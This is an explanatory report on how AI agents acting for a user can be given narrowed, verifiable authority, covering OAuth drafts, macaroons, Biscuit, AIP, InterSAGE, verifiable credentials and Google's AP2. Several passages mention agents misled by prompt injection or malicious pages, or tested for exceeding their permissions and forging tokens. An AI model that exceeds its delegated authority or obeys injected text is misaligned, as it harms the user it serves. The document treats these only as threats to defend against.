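Suppose the developer of Ana's assistant runs its own authorization server. That server signs a receipt when it adds the assistant, and the mail provider's server signs another when it adds the mail agent. The mailbox server can then check the developer's signature on the first receipt instead of relying on the mail provider's account of that step. If the mail provider's server had issued every token in the chain, the receipts would add little, since the same server would have signed both.

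The servers, not the agents, sign these receipts, so a server that accepted the mismatched tokens in the attack described above would also sign a receipt for the false step. That receipt would at least show investigators which server made the mistake. McGuinness also states that receipts don't prove what scope, audience or lifetime applied at an earlier step. The mailbox server can therefore find out that the assistant was involved, but not whether it had permission to read all of Ana's mail or only one message.

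An issuer may start adding receipts partway along a chain, so organisations don't all have to adopt them at once. A token with three actors might then have receipts for only the two most recent. A service that needs the full history can require a receipt for every actor.

### Limiting what each agent can pass on

Sweeney argues that a record of the chain isn't enough and that a server should enforce a limit at every step. The Credential Delegation Protocol, an individual draft from July 2026, puts a delegation server between the agents and the services they use. Ana connects her mail account to this server once, and it stores the resulting OAuth tokens, which the agents never see.

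The assistant gets a delegation token that lists the permitted operations and resources in the Rich Authorization Requests format. The token can also set limits, such as a maximum of ten calls. It should last 15 minutes and may last no more than an hour. When the assistant wants to read a message, it sends this token to the delegation server with proof that it holds the matching private key. The server checks the request against the token, makes the call to the mail provider itself, and returns only the answer.

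To involve the mail agent, the assistant has to request a second, narrower token from the delegation server. The server must verify that the new permissions are a strict subset of the old ones. Taken literally, this means the assistant can't pass on all of its permissions. The server also signs a receipt that contains both agents' identities and the narrowed permissions, which the receipts in McGuinness's proposal leave out. Other drafts let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting a server. Sweeney prefers to keep the server involved so that it can stop a whole chain at once.

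Sweeney writes that this design eliminates credential theft, since a compromised agent has no passwords or OAuth tokens to give away. But the delegation server now stores such tokens for many users, which makes it an attractive target, and a misled agent can still ask it to do anything the agent's delegation token permits. The mail provider also gets less information than it would from a nested `act` claim. The delegation server calls it with an ordinary token for Ana, which identifies her and the delegation server but not the mail agent, so the record of which agent acted stays with the delegation server.

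*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft also from July 2026 and by authors at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, combines six other specifications. It addresses the same gap with a token that refers to a policy instead of relying on scopes. The policy is written in Rego, a language for access rules that a program can evaluate. The draft's example policy allows an agent to add items to a shopping cart if the amount is at most $50. For Ana, the policy could allow a payment of up to $240 to Birch Ltd, and the bank would evaluate it when the transfer order arrives.

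The token also contains a signed record of Ana's consent, including the text the page displayed and how and when she confirmed. This would help in a dispute over what she agreed to. Another of the six parts is the Identity Assertion grant, which lets one organisation's authorization server accept a user's log-in at another.

When one agent passes work to another, the first agent signs a record of the handover. The authorization server checks that the second agent's policy allows no more than the first one's, adds its own signature, and issues a new token. Each entry in this token's `delegation_chain` claim refers to the policy for that step, whereas a nested `act` claim gives only a name. Because the record needs both signatures, neither the first agent nor the server can forge it alone.

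The check on the two policies may be the hardest part to build. A server can compare two lists of permitted operations line by line, but a Rego policy can contain conditions that depend on the time, the amount or other data. It is much harder to work out whether one such policy ever allows something that another forbids. The framework also depends on other unfinished documents. For example, the `delegation_chain` claim comes from *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), a draft whose March version was set to expire on 18 September.

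### Tokens for use inside one organisation

When the assistant orders the transfer, the bank's payment system may have to call other systems inside the bank, such as one that checks for fraud and one that updates the account. If the payment system forwarded the assistant's access token to these systems, each of them could use it to order another payment. If it instead called them under its own name, its requests wouldn't show which customer they were for.

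Transaction Tokens are a proposed solution. The payment system exchanges the assistant's token for a short-lived one that works only inside the bank. The new token identifies Ana and can include signed transaction details, such as the amount, so that a compromised fraud check can't alter them before passing the token on.

The basic design is meant for any software, not just agents. The Actor Profile would add its `act` claim so that the bank's internal systems could detect that an assistant had placed the order. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists Transaction Tokens as a working group draft, with revision 08 dated March 2026. That status means the group has agreed to work on the document but can still change or abandon it.

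| Proposal | Date and standing | Gap it addresses | Separate limit for each agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-behalf-of draft | August 2025, individual draft, expired | The user doesn't approve a named agent | No |
| Actor Profile | April 2026, individual draft | Services describe agents in different ways | No |
| Actor Receipts | April 2026, author's working copy | Services can't check earlier steps | No |
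| Credential Delegation Protocol | July 2026, individual draft | Agents can pass on too much | Yes, the delegation server checks it |
| Integration framework | July 2026, individual draft | Scopes can't express conditions or prove consent | Yes, the authorization server checks it |
| Transaction Tokens | March 2026, adopted draft | Internal systems lose track of the user | No |

### The working group's debate

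The OAuth working group has had trouble keeping up with such proposals. The group met online on 1 June 2026 to discuss agents. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher, who has worked on delegation, had used Anthropic's model Claude to search for relevant drafts. Claude found 32 from the previous six months, including seven on how delegation should work. Fletcher said this was more than he could process, and asked how many of the proposals anyone had deployed and how many an AI had written. He suggested that the group might combine the overlapping drafts, but wondered if it was too early.

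Fletcher also said that `sub` and `act.sub` aren't enough to represent agents and that the group needs a more capable way to describe delegation. He wanted simple cases to stay simple, with further layers for harder ones, such as a parent acting for a child. Bjorn Hjelm objected that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem, and were using different words for the same things.

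Dick Hardt, the editor of the original OAuth 2.0 standard, doubts that OAuth has the right foundation for agents. He is developing a separate protocol called AAuth, which he said had three deployments and four more on the way. He still thinks organisations should keep OAuth where it does what they need. Pieter Kasselman thought that existing OAuth systems could be improved quickly, but that replacing the underlying infrastructure could take nearly a decade.

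Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the group's chairs, said documents the group had already adopted would come first. For anything new, he wanted to see discussion on the mailing list and people willing to implement and deploy it. Fletcher worried that a wider remit wouldn't help if the same three people did all the work.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that Fletcher called a good start, describes how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Its co-authors include employees of OpenAI and Okta. According to Sweeney, WIMSE, an IETF group that works on identities for software, was discussing whether to adopt it. Sweeney criticises the draft because it states the need for detailed delegation rules but leaves them to OAuth.

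The IETF had invited comments on a new draft charter for the OAuth group until the end of May. Sweeney reports that the group got its new charter in June and that its work now explicitly includes agents acting for users. The IETF listed two presentations on use cases and gaps for agents for the group's July sessions, and another on sorting the group's work into clusters. In August, Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026), a blog post from an identity software company, cited a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the group, on identity topics in general.

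The OAuth working group held a series of online meetings in September and scheduled more for October. Flanagan (2026) writes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group is examining whether some of OAuth's old assumptions still hold when software agents act with less direct human involvement. At the 14 September meeting, the group discussed the more general question of how a client can prove that it holds the key to its token, and considered the proposal *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026). Flanagan cautions that the proposals are at different levels of maturity, and that discussing them doesn't mean the group has accepted them.

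## How can an agent hand on part of its authority to another agent?

With token exchange, Ana's assistant must contact the authorization server every time it brings in another agent, and the server decides whether the new token allows less than the old one. The assistant can't narrow the token's permissions itself, because any change to the token would invalidate the issuer's signature.

Other systems let the holder reduce a credential's permissions before passing it on, without contacting anyone. Engineers call this attenuation, and the recipient can't undo it.

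### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposes a credential of this kind for web services. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature.

A macaroon's signature is a message authentication code, which depends on a shared secret key instead of a key pair. Macaroons use a keyed hash, or HMAC, for this. HMAC(*k*, *m*) combines a secret key *k* with a message *m* and produces a short code. Someone who has only the message and its code can't work out the key or compute the code for a different message.

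The service that issues the macaroon chooses a secret root key *K* and computes the first signature from the identifier. Each caveat then adds one step:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *caveat*ᵢ)

Each signature serves as the key for the next one, and the macaroon carries only the latest.

Suppose the mail provider gives Ana's assistant a macaroon for reading her mail. Ana has pointed out the email with invoice 4471, which the provider stores as message 83. The assistant adds a caveat that allows access only to message 83 and passes the restricted macaroon to the mail agent. The mail agent finds that the invoice is a photograph, so it needs a text-recognition program to fetch and convert it. It adds a caveat that ends access in ten minutes, at 10:10, and then passes the macaroon to the program.

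| Holder | Caveats | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | None | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "ana-mail") |
| Mail agent | message = 83 | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "message = 83") |
| Text-recognition program | message = 83, time ≤ 10:10 | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "time ≤ 10:10") |

When the text-recognition program requests the message, the mailbox server looks up *K*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with *s*₂. It then checks every caveat against the request.

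The program could try to keep its access after 10:10 by deleting the time caveat. It would then have to present *s*₁, which the mail agent never gave it. Getting *s*₁ from *s*₂ would mean recovering an HMAC key from the HMAC's output. Changing 10:10 to 11:10 fails for the same reason. The program can add a third caveat, "time ≤ 11:10", because that requires only *s*₂. But the mailbox server requires every caveat to hold, so access still ends at 10:10.

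With OAuth, a server may have to work out which of two permissions allows less. Macaroons avoid this comparison because adding a condition to a permission can't make it allow more.

The mail agent still has *s*₁, so it can read message 83 after 10:10. If it also gave *s*₁ to the text-recognition program, the time limit would have no effect.

### Caveats that a third party confirms

The mailbox server can check the time and the message number by itself, but it can't tell whether Ana has cancelled the errand. For such conditions, Birgisson and colleagues invented third-party caveats. If the server of the assistant's developer keeps track of Ana's errands, the assistant could require its confirmation like this:

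1. The assistant chooses a new random key *r* and sends it to the developer's server with the condition "errand still open". The server encrypts both and returns the result, which only it can decrypt.

2. The assistant adds this encrypted text to the macaroon as a caveat, along with a second copy of *r* that it encrypts with the macaroon's current signature. The new signature covers both.

3. The mail agent sends the encrypted text to the developer's server. If the errand is still open, the server returns a second macaroon, the discharge macaroon, whose chain starts from *r* instead of *K*. The server can add caveats of its own, such as an expiry time one minute away.

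4. The mail agent presents both macaroons to the mailbox server. The server recomputes the first chain, which gives it the signature it needs to decrypt *r*. It can then check the second chain.

The mail provider doesn't need an agreement with the developer, and it doesn't learn what the condition was. Before sending the discharge macaroon, the mail agent ties it to the main one, for example by hashing the two signatures together. Otherwise, a fake mail service that received both could reuse the discharge macaroon elsewhere.

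*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) studied the design formally and showed that the encryption in third-party caveats must detect tampering as well as keep the contents secret. Birgisson and colleagues report that it includes complete proofs for three constructions.

### The cost of a shared key

Only a service that has *K* can check a macaroon, so the mail agent can't tell whether the assistant's macaroon is genuine until it tries to use it. If the mail provider hired another company to run its mailbox servers, it would have to give that company *K*, and an employee there could then create macaroons with no caveats. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage and outline a public-key version. They also concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over older, certificate-based systems are that they are faster and easier to adopt.

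A basic macaroon also doesn't identify its holders. The mailbox server can verify that somebody limited access to message 83, but not that the assistant did so. A nested `act` claim does name the agents, but it doesn't record each one's limits.

Macaroons can work alongside OAuth. In slides from June 2024, Madden (2024) describes support for expressing ordinary token fields, including scope, audience and expiry, as caveats. If several caveats set an expiry time, the earliest applies. But Madden lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, and says the library that most people treat as the standard is quirky and not widely liked.

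### What Biscuit changes

Biscuit is a token format that lets a holder narrow a token's authority offline, as macaroons do, but it uses public-key signatures. Any program with the issuer's public key can therefore verify a token without being able to create one.

A Biscuit token consists of blocks. The issuer uses its private root key to sign the first block, which holds the original permissions. The signature also covers a new public key, and the holder gets the matching private key along with the token. To narrow the token's permissions, the holder writes a second block, creates another key pair, and signs the block and the new public key with the private key it received. It then passes on the token with only the newest private key. A recipient who removed the last block couldn't use the remaining token without the previous private key, which the holder didn't pass on. A holder can also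 seal a token so that no one can add blocks.

The second change concerns how people write restrictions. A macaroon caveat is just a string of bytes, and each service has to invent its own way to encode and test it. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), by the company that developed the format, calls this a challenging user experience. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a logic language in which a program consists of facts and of rules for deriving further facts. Ana's two restrictions could look like this:

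```
// Block 0, from the mail provider
right("read");

// Block 1, from the assistant
check if message(83);

// Block 2, from the mail agent
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-01T10:10:00Z;
```

The word starting with a dollar sign is a variable. When a request arrives, the mailbox server adds facts about it, such as the current time and the message number. It then runs every check in the token, along with its own rules. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

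Datalog can express more than single limits. For example, the assistant could allow the mail agent to open any message whose sender is on a list of Ana's suppliers. A check works only if the mailbox server supplies the facts it refers to. If the server doesn't supply the sender, the check fails and the mail agent can't open anything.

The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, reviewed Biscuit for admission in February 2025, and version 6.0.0 followed in June. The foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit* page lists the project as "incubating". Biscuit has a public specification and libraries in several programming languages.

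### The Agent Identity Protocol

A mail provider that accepts Biscuit tokens still needs to know which agent is calling, where to find that agent's public key, and where in a request to look for the token. *AIP* (Prakash, March 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol to provide these details. The protocol is one researcher's proposal with open-source code, not a standard.

Prakash, whose own design competes with them, assessed two other ways to build narrowing into agent credentials. User Controlled Authorization Networks (UCAN) put each signed JWT inside the next one. According to Prakash, this makes the credential's size grow with the square of the chain's length, and UCAN's simple permission names can't express budgets or time limits. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero proposed Delegation Capability Tokens, which build on macaroons, in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*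 (2026). Prakash approves of their approach but notes that they published no protocol or implementation.

AIP has two kinds of token. The compact token is an ordinary signed JWT with a scope, a budget, a maximum chain length and an expiry time. It suits a single agent that calls a single tool. Its holder can't narrow it, so the issuer has to create a new token of the second kind to start a chain.

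The chained token is a Biscuit token with three kinds of block. Ana's software signs the first, which sets the upper limits for the whole chain. Each agent that passes on the work adds a delegation block and signs it with its own key. This block names both agents, states the narrower permissions and gives the purpose, such as "find invoice 4471". When the job is done, the last agent can add a completion block with a hash of the result and the cost. Unless another party also signs that block, its contents are self-reported.

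Agents of established organisations get names based on internet domains, where services look up the agents' public keys. An agent that exists for a single task can use its public key as its name.

Ana's software signs the first block, so the mail provider has to know that the software's key is authorised to sign for her. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, point out this requirement in a similar proposal from Accenture Labs. A bank or other service would have to register each user's public key before it could recognise tokens the user had signed. Few people have registered a key with their bank today, whereas OAuth needs only their usual log-in.

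### The speed and size of the tokens

Prakash tested the protocol on a single Apple laptop. Checking a compact token took an average of 0.049 milliseconds with the Rust version and 0.189 milliseconds with the Python version. Checking a chained token with five delegation blocks took longer, at 0.745 milliseconds in Rust and 0.447 in Python. Prakash attributes Rust's slower result on the chained token to a library that evaluates the Datalog rules more thoroughly.

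Each delegation block adds roughly 340 to 380 bytes. The size of a five-step chain follows from this and the size of the first block, which is 444 bytes in Python and 520 in Rust:

Python: 444 + 5 × 340 = 2,144 bytes

Rust: 520 + 5 × 380 = 2,420 bytes

The measured sizes were slightly larger, at 2,196 and 2,448 bytes, because the first delegation block is larger than the later ones. They are six to seven times the size of a compact token, but well within the 8-kilobyte limit that Prakash gives for a web request header.

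Prakash also ran a complete job ten times, with one agent passing work to another and both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The protocol accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086 percent. The model's thinking took far longer than the cryptography, so the old objection that public-key signatures are too slow is weak for agents. But all programs ran on the same machine, so the figures exclude the time needed to fetch keys over the internet. Prakash hasn't compared the protocol with a working OAuth system.

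### The 600 attacks

To test security, Prakash ran six attacks a hundred times each:

- An agent used an email tool when it had permission only to search.
- An agent passed on a token that had already reached its maximum chain length.
- An agent presented an expired token.
- An agent presented a token signed with the wrong key.
- An agent left the purpose field empty.
- An agent changed a character in the token.

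AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six attacks, and a system without any credentials stopped none.

Prakash, the protocol's sole author, also designed the attacks and mentions no outside tester. The result shows that the software enforces its own rules. Repeating each attack a hundred times adds little, since a signature check should give the same answer every time, so the evidence is closer to six tests than 600. The two attacks that ordinary JWTs missed break rules that Prakash's protocol introduced, a maximum chain length and a requirement to state a purpose. A dishonest agent could get around the purpose requirement by stating a false one.

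Prakash ran another hundred tests in which an agent tried to add tools, raise its budget or extend its expiry time, and both versions of the software rejected every attempt. The tests did not cover agents that misuse permissions they do have, which Prakash places outside the protocol's scope, along with agents that collude and thieves who reuse a copied token before it expires.

### Rules at every step or set intersection

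When an agent makes a request with one of AIP's chained tokens, the service evaluates the Datalog rules from every step in the chain. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *InterSAGE* that this requires every service to run a Datalog engine and depends on people writing the rules correctly. Their August 2026 design treats an agent's permissions as a set of named capabilities, such as `read_mail`, and narrows them by set intersection.

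A central registry signs a credential for each agent that contains its maximum set, *S*. Four parties narrow this set in turn. The agent's developer declares which capabilities the agent could ever need, and the company that runs it selects some of them. The registry checks that the selection is a subset of the declaration and signs it. Finally, when agent A starts a session with agent B, the two agents' software computes what the session may include:

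*S*(session) = *S*(policy) ∩ *S*(A) ∩ *S*(B)

*S*(policy) is what B's own rules allow A to do. If the assistant has the set {`read_mail`, `send_mail`, `pay`} and the mail agent has {`read_mail`, `delete_mail`, `read_image`}, the session can include only `read_mail`, the one capability they share. Even if the mail agent's rules allowed everything, the assistant couldn't use it to delete mail.

The intersection can also remove too much. It removes `read_image` because the assistant lacks that capability, but agents often call a specialist to do something they can't do themselves. Taken literally, the formula would require the assistant to hold every capability it wants the specialist to use.

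An agent can also create a child agent with its own credential. The child's authority must be a subset of the parent's, its credential can't outlast the parent's, and the delegation chain has a maximum length. The registry must issue the child's credential, so the parent can't create a narrower one offline as it could with a macaroon. If the registry withdraws the parent's credential, the child's fails too.

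Set intersection is easier to check than Datalog, and mistakes in it are easier to spot. But the capabilities are as coarse as OAuth scopes, so unless somebody defines one for message 83, the assistant has to give the mail agent all of `read_mail`. Datalog can specify the message, the time and an amount without new definitions.

The objection about complexity is also weaker for AIP's default settings. Prakash recommends a simple profile in which users specify the tools, budget, chain length and expiry time, and the software turns these into four fixed Datalog checks. Full Datalog is optional, and services stop evaluating it after 1,000 rounds so that an attacker can't stall them with an endless rule.

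Zou and colleagues rate their own design above AIP in several failure scenarios. For example, criminals who took over the company that runs an agent still couldn't give it capabilities its developer hadn't declared. This follows from the design, provided that the registry and the component that guards the agent's private key are sound. So far, Zou and colleagues have only argued for this, and have left detailed proofs and performance tests for later publications.

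### Types of delegation

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, Huawei, June 2026) treats delegation as a kind of contract and distinguishes six types of terms it may contain. One delegation can combine several of them.

| Type | What it means | Example for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do everything the delegator may do | The mail agent can read, send and delete all her mail |
| Scoped | The agent may perform only some actions or use only some data | It can read message 83 |
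| Conditional | The permission holds only in certain circumstances | It can read mail only while it runs on the provider's servers |
| Temporal | The permission holds only at certain times | It can read mail until 10:10 |
| Depth-bounded | The agent may pass on the permission only a set number of times | It can't involve the text-recognition program |
| Group | Several people must approve | Ana and her business partner must both agree to a payment |

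Macaroons and Biscuit tokens handle scoped, conditional and temporal delegation well, because each limit is one more caveat or check. AIP adds a depth limit, but it counts only the steps that agents record. If an agent gives another program a copy of a bearer token, it doesn't add a block, so the count stays the same.

Group approval is harder. A macaroon can use two third-party caveats to require proof from both Ana and her partner. But all caveats must hold, so they can't express "any two of the three partners". That rule would need a separate service to count the approvals and then issue a single proof. Ibrahim and Li's framework takes a similar approach, with a trusted component that checks the approvals before it records the delegation.

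They prefer to keep permissions out of tokens. Their system keeps a graph of who has delegated to whom, and a central service searches it at every request. The text-recognition program could open message 83 only if it had an active session in the right part of the system and a chain of valid delegations connected someone who may read that message to the program. If Ana lost access to a shared mailbox, her agents would lose it at the same moment, even if their delegations were hours from expiring.

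The drawback is that every request depends on the central service, which all agents must be able to reach. Ibrahim and Li tested the system on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. Adding agents to the model increased the median by 30 percent, but the mean more than doubled, because some checks took much longer than the rest.

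Like OAuth, the framework has no general way to tell whether one scope is narrower than another, and Ibrahim and Li leave that comparison to each field of use. Subramanian and Sengupta do the same, even though their proposal has each agent write a new token for the next agent and requires the service to verify that the new token allows no more than the previous one.

### What a narrowed credential proves

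If every check succeeds, the mail provider can be sure that each agent in the chain received no more authority through it than the agent before, but not that the narrowing suited the task. The assistant could pass on its access to Ana's entire mailbox unchanged, and a macaroon without a new caveat would be as valid as one limited to message 83. Even a limit to a single message wouldn't protect Ana if that message were the forged invoice.

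The assistant could restrict the mail agent to message 83 because Ana had pointed out that email. Otherwise, it would have had to let the agent search her mailbox first.

Narrowing also limits each branch of a chain separately, so it doesn't cap what the branches spend in total. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris, and Atlas gives a flight-booking agent $1,500 of it. If Atlas also gave $1,500 each to its hotel, restaurant and local transport agents, every token would be narrower than its own, but together the four agents could spend $6,000. An airline that checks the flight agent's token can't see what the hotel agent has spent. AIP has the same limitation, since each budget is a ceiling for one token and not a running balance. Prakash leaves the task of adding up the agents' spending to the software that runs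 them.

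## What do verifiable credentials and signed payment mandates add?

With most of the credentials described so far, the company that accepts a credential already has an arrangement with the company that issued it. For example, Ana's bank issues a token and its own payment system checks it. But her assistant may deal with companies that have no connection to her bank, such as an online shop it has just found. A verifiable credential lets the shop check statements about Ana or her assistant, and a payment mandate lets it check what the assistant may buy.

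### Issuer, holder and verifier

A verifiable credential is a set of claims, written and signed by an issuer, that its holder can present to any party that trusts the issuer. The holder keeps the credential, often in a wallet app, and decides when to show it. The party that receives it, called the verifier, checks the signature and decides whether the claims are good enough for its purpose. Similarly, a hotel clerk can check a guest's age from a driving licence without phoning the licensing office. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, publishes a common data model for verifiable credentials.

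Suppose Ana's bank issues a credential for her payment card to the wallet app on her phone. When she buys something, the app presents the credential to the shop, which verifies the signature with the bank's public key. The shop can do this without contacting the bank or having dealt with it before.

An access token can be a signed JWT too, so the two may look alike on the inside. They differ mainly in how people use them:

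| | Access token | Verifiable credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts it? | The service for which it was issued | Any party that trusts the issuer |
| What does it state? | A permission at that service | Facts, which may include permissions |
| Who reads it? | The service, but not the client | The holder and each verifier |
| How long does it last? | Often minutes | Often months or years |

The shop still has to decide whose credentials to trust. A fraudster can create a key pair, call himself a bank and sign a credential in Ana's name, and the signature will still verify. The shop therefore needs a list of real banks and their public keys, or must rely on someone who keeps one.

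### Showing only part of a credential

Ana's card credential might contain her name, her address, the card's last four digits and the card network. If a shop needs only the last two, it shouldn't get the rest. With an ordinary signed JWT, the wallet app can't leave anything out, because removing a claim would invalidate the signature. Selective Disclosure for JWTs (SD-JWT), an IETF standard since 2025, solves this with hashes:

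1. For each claim, the bank generates a random value called a salt. It writes the salt, the claim's name and its value into a short text, the disclosure *D*. For the card digits, this could be `["bZNpmTeoL5tY", "card_last_four", "4242"]`.

2. The bank hashes each disclosure and puts only the hashes into the JWT that it signs:

   *h* = Base64url(SHA-256(*D*))

3. The wallet app receives the signed JWT and all the disclosures.

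4. To reveal the card digits, the app sends the JWT and that one disclosure. The shop hashes the disclosure and looks for the result among the signed hashes.

The salt keeps the shop from guessing claims that the app hasn't revealed. Without it, the shop could hash all 10,000 combinations of four digits and look for a match.

The JWT can also contain a public key whose matching private key stays in the wallet app. The app signs a fresh random value from the shop, along with the shop's name and a hash of what it is presenting. Someone who copies the credential can't produce this signature, and a dishonest shop can't reuse the presentation elsewhere.

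Selective disclosure lets Ana withhold her name, but two shops that compare records can still recognise her because the bank's signature is the same each time she uses the credential.

### Three tokens for a user, an agent and a delegation

The lead author of the OpenID Foundation's white paper had already worked on a design for agents. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person allowed. They extend OpenID Connect, in which an OpenID provider logs a user in and vouches for her to other services. Their framework has three tokens:

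| Token | Who signs it? | What does it contain? |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The OpenID provider | Information about the user, as in an everyday log-in |
| Agent-ID token | The OpenID provider | The agent's identifier, and possibly its documentation, abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | The user | References to the other two tokens, the permissions and an expiry time |

Ana would log in to her OpenID provider, register the assistant there and sign a delegation token. The assistant's supplier could handle the registration in the background. The delegation token can refer to the other two tokens by their hashes, so a dishonest program can't pair Ana's delegation with another agent's identity. The delegation token can also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address where services report what the agent did.

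South and colleagues illustrate the Agent-ID token with the example of a doctor whose agent suggests diagnoses. The agent logs in to a medical portal as the doctor and gets access to all the patient's records, including a specialist's video. It can process only text, so it ignores the video and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had included this limitation, the portal could have requested that a person watch the video.

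As with AIP, Ana would need a signing key that services can link to her. In an appendix, South and colleagues let the OpenID provider issue the token instead. Services would then have to trust the provider's claim that Ana agreed.

Verifiable credentials could contain these tokens or replace them. South and colleagues see advantages in replacing them, because an OpenID provider that takes part in every check can track which services Ana's agents use, and users may have to log in again for each new service. But developers already have well-tested OpenID Connect software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting their audience, and would have to rebuild much of it for verifiable credentials. South and colleagues expect a mixture to be the most practical.

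### Turning an instruction into a rule

Someone also has to write the permissions that go into the delegation token. Ana can express them most easily in everyday language, but a phrase such as "private emails" can mean different things to different readers. Formal access rules are unambiguous, and ordinary software can enforce them, but they are long and tedious to write.

South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's instruction into an access rule and that a person check the rule. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write in folders about "projectAlpha" but not in those with financial data. The model looks up which folders exist and writes a rule that lists the project's folders and denies access to one called "financials2023". The user corrects the rule if necessary and approves it.

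The rule directly restricts the data and tools the agent can reach, and only indirectly the tasks it can perform. South and colleagues prefer this because a folder has clear boundaries, whereas a task such as "draft a financial report" doesn't. If a malicious web page misleads the agent, it still can't open the financial folder, but it can change the project's files in any way because it has permission to write to them.

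The same method could work between two agents. If a project manager's agent asks an accounting agent for figures, the accounting agent replies with its interpretation of the permissions, such as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in the 2025 transactions. The user or the first agent approves that interpretation before the work starts. If the first agent approves it, one language model is checking another without human review.

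The paper offers no experimental evidence for any of this. South and colleagues cite earlier systems that turn plain language into database restrictions, but leave it to future work to test how reliably a model translates permissions. *Position*, the version for the machine learning conference ICML 2025, is a position paper that argues for building such infrastructure.

South and colleagues list ways the translation could fail. A reviewer may miss a subtle error, especially in a long rule. An attacker may use prompt injection to make the model write a rule that allows too much. Rules also go out of date. If someone later adds a folder called "financials2024" to the project, a rule that excludes only the old folder might let the agent into the new one.

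### Agents from other organisations

If a software company's coding agent wants to use another company's code-review tool, the agent's developer normally has to register the agent with that company first. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. It is an individual IETF draft from August 2026, written mostly by Cisco employees, and expires in February 2027.

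The proposal builds on an adopted OAuth draft in which a client's identifier is a web address. The authorization server fetches the client's metadata from that address, such as its name and the location of its public keys. Diaconu and colleagues add a verifiable credential to this metadata. The credential must contain the agent's identifier and type, the scopes it may request and the issuing organisation. It can also include security certifications and the number of times the agent may pass on its authority.

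When agent A delegates to agent B, the draft computes B's permissions as the intersection of four sets:

*S*(B) = *S*(A may pass on) ∩ *S*(B's credential) ∩ *S*(A's grant) ∩ *S*(local policy)

So an agent can hold a permission that it isn't allowed to delegate. For example, Ana's assistant could be allowed to read and send mail but to delegate only reading. When agent A delegates to agent B, B can't use a skill that A lacks, as with the set intersections in InterSAGE.

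The draft says that organisations shouldn't need a separate arrangement with every partner, but its security rules still require some preparation for each one. An authorization server must accept credentials only from organisations on an explicit list, because a valid signature alone isn't enough. Someone should also work out beforehand what the other organisation's scopes mean locally. The two companies may not have to exchange keys or register each agent, but the tool's owner must decide in advance to trust the agent's company.

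In the draft's flow, the server finds both the credential and the keys for checking it through the agent's web address, so an attacker who takes over that address could replace both. Diaconu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no fallback. They also criticise ordinary client metadata for being public, but their example puts a complete credential in the same public document, and hiding parts of it would require a further step.

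They compare four approaches and conclude that only theirs meets all six of their requirements, but they don't report a test or a working deployment.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses verifiable credentials, which can describe almost anything, as signed statements of what an agent may buy. Google announced it in September 2025 with three kinds of statement: an Intent Mandate for purchases made in the user's absence, a Cart Mandate for a particular basket, and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the money.

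AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which has two kinds of mandate instead. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider, the company (such as a digital wallet provider) that supplies the payment details. With this split, the merchant doesn't need to see Ana's card details, and her wallet provider doesn't need to know what she bought.

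Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets constraints for a purchase the agent has not found yet, and a closed mandate authorises one finalised purchase. If Ana is present at the checkout, she approves the basket and signs the closed mandates. If she wants the assistant to buy something while she is asleep, she signs open mandates beforehand, and the assistant signs the closed ones.

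| Document | Signer if Ana is present | Signer if Ana is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Offer with the goods and price | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Not needed | Ana |
| Closed mandates | Ana | Assistant |
| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | Merchant and payment processor |

AP2 is still an unfinished standard. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Two working groups there, one on agent authentication and one on payments, are due to continue developing the specification. The sample code remains on the project's public site.

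### A purchase with a $200 limit

AP2 starts with card payments and lists bank transfers as a later addition, so Ana's payment to Birch Ltd isn't a good example. Suppose instead that she wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers and will pay up to $200. With the figures from AP2's own example, the purchase works like this:

1. The assistant drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate allows one pair of these sneakers from one merchant. The Payment Mandate sets the price limit, names the same merchant and contains a hash of the Checkout Mandate. Both include the assistant's public key and expire after an hour.

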